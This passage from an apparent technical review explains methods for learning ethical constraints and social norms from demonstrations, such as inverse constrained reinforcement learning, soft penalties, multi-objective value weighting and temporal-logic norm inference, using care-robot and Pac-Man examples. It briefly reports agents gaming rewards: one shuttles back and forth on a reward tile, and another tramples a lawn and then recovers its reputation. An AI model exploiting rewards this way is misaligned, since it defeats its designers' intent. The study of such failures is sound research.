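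*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2021) adds the practical argument that the "do this" part of a task is often easy to write down, while the "do not do that" part is hard. This seems right for a care robot. "Deliver the medicine quickly" is a short instruction, but a list of everything a decent nurse wouldn't do on the way would be very long.

### Ten trips down the corridor

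Suppose a nurse carries medicine from the pharmacy to a patient's room and loses one point for every step. The short route takes four steps and cuts through another resident's bedroom and a linen room. The long route takes six steps along the corridor.

Most methods assume that the expert usually picks a good route but not always the best one. The probability of a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) is

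- P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z if τ is feasible, and 0 if it breaks a constraint

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), that method matches the average features of the expert's behaviour and otherwise assumes that the behaviour is as random as possible.

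| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability with no constraint | Probability if the bedroom is off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Long | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 1 |

Now suppose the nurse takes the long route all ten times. With no constraint, the probability of this is 0.119¹⁰, or about 6 in 10 billion. If the bedroom is off limits, the probability is 1. The program infers that the nurse won't walk through the bedroom.

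But ruling out the linen room also raises the probability to 1. So does ruling out both rooms, or every place in the building that the nurse never entered. A hundred more trips down the corridor wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict those trips equally well. The difference matters once the robot has a new errand. If the bedroom has a second door that offers a shortcut to someone else, a robot that has learned to avoid only the linen room will walk through the bedroom.

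Demonstrations of other errands can resolve some of this ambiguity. If the nurse goes through the linen room on her way to the laundry, the linen room must be allowed, so the bedroom is probably the one that is off limits.

The demonstrations don't show whether she was obeying a constraint. She may take the corridor because she likes its view of the garden. If the view is worth 4 points to her, the long route is worth −2, and ten long trips in a row have a probability of 0.28 without any constraint. A program that assumes she cares only about speed will wrongly infer that the shorter route is forbidden.

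### Adding one prohibition at a time

Ruling out everything the expert never did always fits the demonstrations perfectly, which makes it useless as an explanation. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by building up the list of constraints slowly:

1. Calculate how likely each trajectory is, given the known reward and the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate constraint (a state, an action or a feature such as "wet floor"), add up the probability of the trajectories it would rule out. Discard any candidate that would rule out a demonstration.
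3. Add the candidate that rules out the most probability.
4. Stop when the best remaining candidate hardly improves the match between the model's predictions and the demonstrations.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best single step each time and never undoes a step. Scobee and Sastry prove that, after any number of steps, the chosen constraints rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

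Scobee and Sastry measure the match between predictions and demonstrations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose there is also a nine-step route through the chapel, which nurses avoid out of respect for the people praying there. Putting the bedroom off limits reduces the divergence from 2.13 to 0.05. Putting the chapel off limits too would remove the last 0.05, but the program stops because this is less than the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their main examples. The chapel route is so slow that a nurse in a hurry would rarely take it anyway, so her absence from the chapel is only weak evidence that it is off limits.

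This is a serious limitation for ethics, because the method can learn a prohibition only if breaking it would have been useful during the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry also saw this limitation in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The program never found one of the true constraints, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right has almost no reason to make that move.

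The researchers also tried the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares. The program had learned a reward from earlier walks across the empty floor. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and wrongly marked three clear ones.

Step 2 discards any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so a single violation can make the method discard a valid constraint. If a nurse once ran through the bedroom to reach a patient in cardiac arrest, the program treats walking through bedrooms as acceptable.

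### A network in place of the list

A greedy search over individual states is impractical for a robot whose joints can be at any angle. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of constraints with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1. The feasibility of a trajectory is the product of the feasibilities of its steps. With nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the product is 0.009, so one bad step makes the whole trajectory nearly infeasible.

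Training alternates between two stages. In the first, an ordinary reinforcement learner finds a policy that earns as much reward as it can under the current constraint. In the second, the network raises the feasibility of steps in the expert's trajectories and lowers the feasibility of steps in the learner's. These changes cancel out where the two behave alike, but if the learner takes a shortcut that the expert avoids, the shortcut's feasibility falls and the learner has to find another way in the next round. An extra term pushes feasibility towards 1 everywhere to discourage needless prohibitions.

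In one task, an agent earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a golden tile on a rectangular track. An agent without constraints stepped back and forth on one tile instead of driving around the track. The researchers tested whether a constraint learned from an expert who drove properly would stop this, and their method matched the expert's performance.

They also taught a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, not to go too far backwards, and gave the learned constraint to two other robots: an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple robot that moves like a point. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two other methods prevented all violations in these robots but prohibited so much else that the robots earned less reward than ones with no constraint. A low violation rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a program has learned the right constraint.

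Anwar and colleagues' network evaluates each step separately, so it can't represent a norm like "notify the doctor after a second refusal". Newer systems such as *ILCL* (2025), however, learn constraints that refer to earlier events.

### Constraints with a price

The nurse who ran through the bedroom in an emergency was probably right. To learn from people like her, a program needs soft constraints, which an agent may sometimes break. The term has two meanings. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey, a soft constraint limits the average cost over many trajectories, for example to one bedroom visit in ten deliveries. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) use it for a penalty the agent receives for each violation. They have ethics in mind, and write that constraints typically arise from "morals, norms, or rules".

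Their program subtracts unknown penalties from the known reward and adjusts them until the model predicts each penalised thing as often as the demonstrators did it. Suppose the nurse cuts through the bedroom on one delivery in ten. Without a penalty, the model predicts this on 88% of deliveries, so the program raises the penalty for entering the bedroom. It stops at about 4.2. The short route through the bedroom is then worth −8.2 and the long one −6, and the model predicts the short route on 10% of deliveries.

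This handles occasional violations, but it also lets a long enough detour outweigh the resident's privacy. If building work made the corridor route ten steps long, the short route would score −8.2 and the corridor −10, so the robot would go through the bedroom 86% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the nurse went in. If it was for a cardiac arrest, the robot should learn an exception for emergencies. A penalty that is the same every day can't represent that exception, and the program could learn it only if somebody had included "emergency" among the features.

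Glazier and colleagues tested the method in 9-by-9 grids where agents lost 4 points for each straight move and 50 for each violation, and one move in ten failed and went in a random direction. With enough demonstrations, the program almost never inferred a constraint that didn't exist. However, a detour of up to twelve extra straight moves would lose an agent fewer points than a violation, so agents in such a small grid would rarely choose to violate a constraint. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the close trade-offs for which soft constraints are most useful.

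In another test, they moved the learned penalties to a new grid with a different layout. With these penalties as a starting point and 50 demonstrations from the new grid, the program learned faster and earned more reward than when it started from scratch. An earlier Pac-Man player that switched between an ethical policy and a game-playing one couldn't have made this kind of transfer.

The program can also convert a penalty into a nominal probability that something is off limits. It passes (penalty − σ)/σ through an S-shaped curve, where σ measures how much rewards vary. A penalty of 3σ gives 0.88, and a penalty of zero gives 0.27, even though the program has found no sign of a constraint in that case. The result is a rescaled penalty, useful for comparing constraints between tasks, and should not be read as the actual chance that a constraint exists.

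### Asking for a level of confidence

A hospital would probably want to know how much confidence to place in a learned constraint before using a robot on a ward. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that level of confidence.

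It does this by learning a probability distribution for each trajectory's feasibility instead of a single number, and using a cautious value from the low end. As a simplified example, suppose four demonstrations resemble a new trajectory and none count against it. A standard way to represent this evidence is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 1. Its average is 0.83, but at 90% confidence the program would use 0.63, because there is a 90% chance that the true feasibility is higher. With forty similar demonstrations, the cautious value rises to 0.95, so the robot can do more at the same level of confidence.

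The user can also tell when there are too few demonstrations, because the best policy under the cautious constraint earns too little reward to be useful. The user can then collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence. In tests with a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, going from 100 to 200 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward, and violations ended below 20% each time.

At 70% confidence, violations fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks. Every method failed on the fifth, a pendulum task that strongly rewards swinging too far left. The 70% is the confidence that the inferred constraint is strict enough, so it does not mean that the robot will break the real constraint at most 30% of the time. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee zero violations and that it assumes infallible experts.

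In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present a program that estimates a value for every action by combining its expected reward with an assessment of how safe the resulting states are. The program doesn't require a confidence level.

### How often the learned policies break the rules

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared four methods on seven tasks. One used a plain classifier to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, and another subtracted a penalty from the reward for behaviour that didn't look like the expert's. The third was the maximum entropy method of Scobee and Sastry in Anwar and colleagues' neural version. The benchmark's own method learned a distribution over constraints. The table gives the percentage of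 test runs in which the final policy broke the true constraint:

| Task | Classifier | Reward penalty | Maximum entropy | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant (robot) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker (robot) | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer (robot) | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
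| Highway, distance | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

No method did best everywhere. The reward penalty's policies drove badly on the highway, although the method appears to do well there. Their average reward in the speed task was −19.3, compared with −0.9 for the distribution method and 1.0 for maximum entropy.

These are poor results for constraints that a person could state in a few words. The highway rules were to stay below 40 metres per second and to keep at least 20 metres from other cars, and the distribution method broke the distance rule in almost a third of its runs. The demonstrations were also cleaner than real ones would be. The other cars followed recorded traffic, but the "expert" was a trained agent that had access to the true constraint, so that the researchers could check the answers. When they mixed in demonstrations that broke the constraint, violations rose significantly. The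 maximum entropy method was the most robust, until 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation.

Most of these methods let the learner practise between rounds, when it may break the constraint it is meant to learn. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous on a hospital ward. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids the problem by using only safe demonstrations. The program first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then generates small changes to the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats these as probable violations. In simulated robot tasks, this led to more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of data.

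The inference assumes that the expert is efficient, at least compared with nearby alternatives. If the nurse takes a slightly clumsy path around a table, the program may infer that the direct path is forbidden.

### When it is already too late to brake

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect learner would not, in general, recover the constraint that the expert had in mind, although everything above assumes it would.

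A nurse is pushing a heavy trolley down a narrow corridor towards a man in a wheelchair, and she wants to avoid hitting him. In control theory, the states in which the trolley is touching him make up the failure set. If the trolley moves at 1 metre per second and can slow down by only 0.5 metres per second each second, it needs 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre to stop. So if it is half a metre away from him at that speed, it will hit him. The states from which failure is unavoidable, together with the failure set, make up the backward reachable tube.

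A careful nurse never enters any of these states. Telling her to stay out of the tube would therefore not change her behaviour at all, and it follows that nobody can tell from her behaviour which of the two rules she is following. Qadri and colleagues prove this, and then prove that an idealised learner will settle on the larger set. Their argument has three steps:

1. With no constraint yet, the learner's somewhat random policy has some chance of visiting every state.
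2. The expert's policy is also somewhat random, so it has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube, but none of visiting a state inside it.
3. A classifier that separates the two scores each state by the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's. This ratio is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so the learner marks exactly the tube as off limits.

Real experts don't visit every safe state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which uses the result to train safety filters for robots, notes that the learner may also mark the unvisited safe states as off limits.

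Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction much more sharply than the other. They trained an existing method on about 200 demonstrations from each car and compared the learned constraints with the tubes they had computed directly. The constraints roughly matched the tubes, and the less agile car's constraint was larger, although the obstacle was the same. For a very agile machine, the tube is hardly bigger than the failure set, which may be why earlier researchers, who mostly tested agile robots, didn't notice the difference.

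This matters when we transfer a constraint from one machine to another. Suppose a light robot can slow down by 2 metres per second each second, so that it stops from the same speed in 25 centimetres. If it uses the heavy trolley's constraint, it will keep a metre away from people unnecessarily, which may make some tasks impossible.

The opposite transfer, from a light robot to a heavy trolley, can be safe if the trolley plans far enough ahead. The inherited constraint rules out states where a light robot couldn't stop. To avoid entering one, the trolley will begin to brake a metre away. If it checks only its next step, it will brake too late.

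Qadri and colleagues also say that a clumsy machine becomes too cautious if it inherits a constraint from a moderately agile one. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. The clumsy machine must stay out of its own tube anyway, and they assume that this tube contains the more agile machine's. The inherited constraint therefore doesn't restrict it any further.

The same confusion could easily affect constraints unrelated to braking. A night nurse who needs two minutes to cross the ward may never go to the far end while a confused patient is awake, because she doesn't want the patient to fall with nobody there to help. A program that watches her will learn to stay away from the far end, a rule that reflects both her moral concern and her walking speed.

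Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint from each of several machines with different abilities, and keeping only the states that all the constraints rule out. With the heavy trolley and the light robot, this leaves the 25 centimetres that the light robot needs. Adding more agile machines would bring the result closer to the failure set. They leave this for future work. The risk is that if one learner fails to mark a dangerous state, the combined constraint will omit it too.

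They also suggest learning constraints in terms of features that don't depend on how a machine moves, such as whether the trolley touches anyone. Such constraints would probably transfer better, but someone would have to choose the features, much as the Andersons' ethicist had to choose the duties.

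## Combining a learned constraint with a task

A care robot that has learned to stay out of residents' bedrooms still has to deliver medicine. If the constraint is a list of forbidden actions, the robot can exclude them and look for the fastest route using the remaining actions. If the constraint is a penalty, the robot can subtract it from the task reward. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) instead trained one policy for the task and another for acceptable behaviour, and used a third program to switch between them.

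### Pac-Man without eating ghosts

The researchers tested the idea on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each of 97 dots and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Each of two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which the player can eat them for 200 points each. They decided that eating ghosts was unacceptable, but conveyed this to the learner only through 100 recorded games in which the player avoided it.

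The learner used inverse reinforcement learning to find a weight for each of four features. As a check, the researchers also ran it on 100 games by a player that simply wanted points:

| Feature | Points in the game | Weight learned from point-seeking games (× 1,000) | Weight learned from ghost-avoiding games (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | 10 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Game won | 500 | 138.80 | 55.07 |
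| Ghost eaten | 200 | 282.49 | −970.59 |
| Game lost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The weight for eating a ghost changes from positive to strongly negative, as it should. The sizes of the other weights are less reliable. In the real game, a loss subtracts as many points as a win adds, but in the weights learned from point-seeking games, a loss counts almost seven times as much as a win. Noothigattu and colleagues say these weights still lead to nearly the same play, which is an example of the familiar problem that many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

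Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced the two policies. Over 100 games, the reward policy, trained on the game's own points, averaged 1675.86 points. The constraint policy, trained on the weights learned from the ghost-avoiding games, averaged 1268.52 points and ate three ghosts in total. A player that eats no ghosts can score at most 1370.

### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues give two reasons not to use the constraint policy all the time, even though it behaves well. People may be good at showing what to avoid without being good at the task, and they may not demonstrate its dangerous or tedious parts at all. An agent that also learns from the task's own reward can fill these gaps. The researchers could have added the two rewards together and trained one policy, but they kept two policies so that an observer could see which one was in control at any moment.

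The program that switches is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine. It repeatedly chooses among a few options, sees how well each choice pays, and learns which option suits which situation. Here the options are the two policies, and the only thing it knows about the situation is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step it receives

- payoff = λ × (constraint reward + future constraint reward) + (1 − λ) × (points + future points)

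where the future terms are estimates, discounted because they lie ahead. The user sets λ. At 0 the bandit should always choose the reward policy, and at 1 always the constraint policy.

The agent ate many ghosts at every λ up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, rather than gradually fewer as λ rose. A user who chose 0.2 to get a somewhat restrained agent would therefore get one with no restraint. The researchers rescaled the learned weights to match the size of the game's points, which makes eating a ghost worth about −930. In a rough calculation that ignores the future, the reward for eating one is 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which reaches zero when λ is about 0.18. Future rewards probably explain why the observed change came at a higher λ. Every ghost is worth the same, so they all stop being worth eating at about the same λ.

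At moderate settings, the agent switched between policies sensibly. It played for points until it ate a capsule, followed the constraint policy while any ghost was scared, when it could break the rule, and then went back to playing for points.

Pac-Man is a weak test of whether switching is worthwhile, though. The constraint policy already scored within about 100 points of the maximum for a player that eats no ghosts, so there was little left to gain.

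### Who gave the demonstrations

A program, not a person, played the 100 ghost-avoiding games. The researchers trained it on the game's points plus a hand-written penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then had it make a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. They say that they would ideally have used human players, and that they wrote the penalty only to generate demonstrations. In a real application nobody would have the exact constraint, so people would have to demonstrate it.

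They also gave the learner "ghosts eaten" as one of its four features, explaining that the game's own reward depends on exactly those four.

Both choices are reasonable for checking that the method works, because the right answer is known. But the experiment shows only that the learner can recover a hand-written penalty using a feature it was given. Without that feature, the learner could not have expressed the prohibition. A nurse's log has no column for "privacy violated", so a system learning from it would have to work out that she was protecting privacy, which is much of the problem. Noothigattu and colleagues list learning without hand-picked features as future work.

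### Is it wrong to eat a ghost?

Knoks and Slavkovik raise a more basic objection, drawing on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality has in common with other standards for action, such as self-interest. The same action can be good for the agent and morally wrong, so we need to be able to apply the two standards separately. They argue that in reinforcement learning this requires a separate moral reward function. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward under that function.

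The Pac-Man agent has no such function. Its learned weights are negative for both eating a ghost (−971) and losing the game (−234). Losing at Pac-Man isn't considered immoral, so a negative weight can't mark an act as wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the weights mix game rewards with intended moral penalties, and that there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral.

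Subtracting the game's known points from the learned weights doesn't quite isolate the moral constraint. If we rescale the weights so that a dot is worth 10 and then subtract the points, the remainder is −3,618 for eating a ghost, −325 for losing and −306 for winning. The prohibition on eating ghosts stands out, but the remainder also includes a penalty for winning.

A better reply to the objection is to keep the learned constraint and the task reward separate from the start. Glazier and colleagues already do this with their learned penalties, so the objection applies to the Pac-Man design and not to learning from demonstrations in general. Whether such a penalty is *moral* still depends on why the demonstrators avoided the penalized behavior.

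Keeping the constraint separate from the task reward is also useful in practice. If a care home moves its robot from delivering medicine to collecting laundry, a blended reward will still encourage it to deliver medicine. A separate penalty for entering bedrooms can be added to the reward for the new task.

Knoks and Slavkovik require a separate ethical function, but such a function can still encode bad morals. They discuss an earlier toy problem, "Cake or Death", in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. The problem has a separate ethical function, which gives 3 points for the killing in one of the two possible situations.

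### Separate rewards, strictly ranked

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) write an ethical reward separate from the agent's individual reward. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit someone, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The individual reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for any other step. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting someone, which a norm forbids, and +1 for using the bin, which is praiseworthy.

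Three policies are each best for some weight on the ethical reward. The table gives their expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the totals at three weights:

| Policy | Individual | Ethical | Total at weight 2 | Total at weight 6 | Total at weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ethics | 4.67 | −0.50 | **3.67** | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Never hit anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.67 | **2.15** | 2.39 |
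| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 2.03 | **2.51** |

The best policy changes at weights of about 5.2 and 7, as abruptly as in Pac-Man. But here the designer calculates these weights in advance and picks one just above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists for any finite problem in which fully ethical behaviour is possible.

The agent learns from a single weighted sum, but the designer still has the separate ethical function, which gives −1 for hitting someone whatever the total is. Someone has to write that function. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer this approach because watching people may teach an agent their habits rather than their ethics. For example, if a robot sent to buy something must never steal it, they want that norm stated explicitly.

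*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several values ranked in strict order of priority. A lower-ranked value matters only when options tie on all the higher ones. The agent's own task counts as a value called "achievement", which must never be ranked first.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem, any strict ranking of values can be replaced by a weighted sum with suitable weights. Suppose three actions are scored on three values, in order of priority. The first scores 8, 4 and 3, the second 8, 1 and −2, and the third 2, 5 and 3. The third action ranks last because it scores lowest on the top value. The other two tie on that value, so the first wins on the next one. Weights of 4, 3 and 1 give totals of 47, 33 and 26, which is the same order. The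 proof is consistent with the four medical verdicts that no weights could fit, because those verdicts followed no strict ranking. Autonomy outweighed harm for the man who refused an antibiotic, but harm outweighed autonomy for the man who denied his cancer.

Knoks and Slavkovik find this design much closer to what morality requires, but they object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, yet in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. They also object to treating achievement as a moral value. If it ranks above any real moral value, the agent will sometimes put its task ahead of morality.

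I would put the blame for that second problem on the strict ranking as well.

Even the smallest gain in a higher-ranked value outweighs any loss in a lower-ranked one, so a car that ranked achievement last would abandon a journey for a slight gain in comfort. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, and reports that the car's behaviour depends on how those values are ranked.

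### Learning the values and their weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, learn the separate rewards instead of writing them by hand. People supply only the names of the values. The program first learns one reward function per value, which represents what that value means in practice, and then learns how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

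In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly longer one on the highway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so they take the highway. If the same driver ranked efficiency strictly above sustainability, they would take the city route.

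To learn what sustainability means, the program needs experts to compare pairs of routes on that value alone and rate how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. For these two routes, the experts would answer 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, in favour of the highway. The program learns the weights from the agent's behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning.

In a simulated fire, where agents balanced professional caution against saving as many people as possible, the learned model matched the agents' preferences in over 99% of test comparisons. On a map of Shanghai's roads, it matched them in at least 95%. But the inferred weights were sometimes wrong. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so both sets of weights explain the same trips.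 The predictions could fail if faster roads no longer saved fuel.

The conditions also made the learner's task easier. The agents were programs, and the learner inferred their weights from their complete policies rather than from a limited set of recorded trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value. In a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort agents into groups and learn a set of weights for each. A designer would still have to decide whose weights a robot ought to have.

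### Rewards that depend on reputation

Some constraints should never be broken, while others are only matters of politeness. In *HAVA*, Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) criticize methods such as the Pac-Man one for mixing the two. Their system has written rules for safety and law, which the agent cannot break because the system replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The system learns social norms from data, and the agent can break those but receives a penalty for doing so.

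The system penalises violations through a reputation between 0 and 1. It multiplies every positive task reward by the agent's reputation, so an agent with a reputation of 0.26 gets 26 points for a goal worth 100. A low reputation also makes negative rewards up to twice as bad. A serious violation reduces the reputation to 0, and good behaviour restores it, slowly at first and then faster. The parameter α sets the speed of recovery, which takes four steps at α = 10 and 45 steps at α = 0.1.

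In a small grid world, the social norm was to keep off the lawn, and the agent could choose between three routes to a goal worth 100 points. Varys and colleagues calculated what each was worth:

| α | Most lawn | Some lawn | No lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **86** | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | **75** | 67 |
| 1.6 | −7 | **73** | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | **67** |

If forgiveness is quick, the agent does best by trampling the lawn and recovering its reputation before it reaches the goal. Any agent that gets most of its reward at the end can exploit this loophole, so the designer has to close it by choosing a low enough α.

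The larger test was a simulated road junction where the agent had to give way to another vehicle. The "human" drivers, also simulated, took between 217 and 225 time steps to get through. With only the written rules, the agent took about 150, accelerating hard to avoid waiting. With only the learned norms, it took about 160, accelerating gently but crossing without giving way. With both, and α = 0.1, it took about 225, and its driving did not differ significantly from the human drivers' in a statistical test.

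The comparison with learned norms alone is a little unfair, because the researchers had also switched off the simulator's own safety rules. It still shows the danger of relying on a learned penalty to prevent something that must never happen. The written rules also have a gap. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may copy any antisocial but legal habit in the data.

Unlike the Pac-Man weights, this design identifies violations, because a forbidden action breaks a written rule and a rude one lowers the reputation. But the reputation is a single number, so it can show that a care robot misbehaved a few minutes ago, but not that a patient has refused twice and the doctor still needs to know.

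## Learning norms that depend on what happened earlier

Consent stays in force until the person withdraws it, so the right action depends on an earlier answer that the robot may no longer be able to observe. If a resident agrees to let a care robot help her wash and then falls silent, the robot should carry on, because she hasn't changed her mind. If she had refused before falling silent, it should keep away.

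This is hard to capture with rewards, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that depends only on the current state. If the two silences are the same state, that policy does the same thing in both, whatever the reward function is. Adding a field for her last answer to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then be higher for helping when the field contains "yes" and for keeping away when it contains "no".

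Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give a minimal example with three states, which we can picture as a laundry, a lobby and a ward. A robot that enters the lobby from the laundry must go on to the ward, and one that enters from the ward must go on to the laundry. Suppose a robot without memory turns towards the ward with probability x each time it is in the lobby. In the long run it also arrives from the ward with probability x, so it wrongly goes back where it came from with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is at least one half. Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate at 50% for every such policy, but a robot that always turns the same way is wrong on every visit after the first.

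### Writing down the consent norm

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, can express rules of this kind. It starts with propositions that are true or false at each step, joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds four operators:

- X p (next): p is true at the next step
- G p (always): p is true now and at every later step
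- F p (eventually): p is true now or at some later step
- p U q (until): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, use it to write a consent norm for a care robot. Their propositions are consentGiven, consentWithdrawn and careGiven. The last one records what the robot did at the previous step, so "X careGiven" means that the robot gives care now. The norm is:

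- G ( (consentGiven → (X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → (¬X careGiven) U consentGiven) )

Whenever the person consents, the robot gives care until they withdraw consent, and whenever they withdraw it, the robot gives no care until they consent again. If the person consents at step 1, withdraws consent at step 4 and is otherwise silent, the robot must give care at steps 1 to 3 and stop at step 4.

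The formula has a small flaw. "Until" requires the second event to happen eventually, so if a resident never withdraws her consent, the formula is false even when the robot behaves perfectly. This doesn't matter in the simulation, where both signals keep arriving at random. For a real resident, the designers would need a weaker version of "until", which also allows the first condition to hold forever.

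### Searching for a norm in behaviour

Kasenberg and colleagues call learning such formulas from demonstrations "norm inference". *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) introduced the algorithm, which looks for short formulas that the demonstrator violates much less than a robot acting at random would.

It measures violations by finding the fewest steps that must be deleted from the record to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. For example, under the norm "always stay out of the bedroom" and a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that is in the bedroom at steps 2 and 5 has a violation cost of 0.9² + 0.9⁵ = 1.40, leaving aside what happens after the recording. If random movement would have an average violation cost of 4, the norm scores 1.40 − 4 = −2.60, and lower is better. The comparison with random behaviour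 rules out empty norms such as "always be somewhere", which scores 0 because no behaviour can violate it.

Kasenberg and colleagues describe this cost as treating a long violation as worse than a short one. That is true in the bedroom example but not always for consent. Suppose a person withdraws consent, the robot ignores this for twenty steps, and the person then consents again. Deleting the one step where consent was withdrawn makes the whole record obey the norm, provided the robot behaves properly from then on. Ignoring the person for twenty steps therefore adds no more to the cost than ignoring them for two, which is hard to defend as a measure of how serious the violation was.

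The program uses an automaton as its memory, like those MedEthEx uses to ask its questions. A simplified version of the consent norm needs three automaton states: no answer yet, consent in force, and consent withdrawn. The automaton stays in its current state until a signal moves it to another. The program pairs these states with the states of the world, so a policy can follow the norm using only the current pair. Each candidate formula has its own automaton, so the program tries a different memory with each norm.

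The search works like the genetic algorithm that set METHAD's weights, but it evolves 100 formulas over 50 generations. It returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both length and fit.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried this in two small worlds. In one, an agent kept trying to reach a good state but had only a 1% chance of success each time. When the program used only the outcomes, it found the right norm, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs. When it also used the agent's choice of actions, it found the norm in all 20. Including actions matters for ethics because a nurse who tries to calm a patient and fails is still following a norm.

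The other world, a room with a vacuum-cleaning robot, had 77 states. The true norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The program never returned this norm, and instead returned shorter formulas such as "always clean" and "always eventually clean". A run that considered actions took about nine hours on average. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a plain reward would have been enough in both worlds, so neither world tested whether the method can learn norms that require memory, which is the motivation for the method.

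### The consent experiment

The consent norm appears to provide the missing test. In each trial, a planner given the formula produced 30 trajectories of 30 steps, with each signal having a 0.1 probability of occurring at every step. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from these trajectories and ran the resulting policy. In all 500 trials, the policy did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of steps, either giving care without consent or withholding it when the person wanted it.

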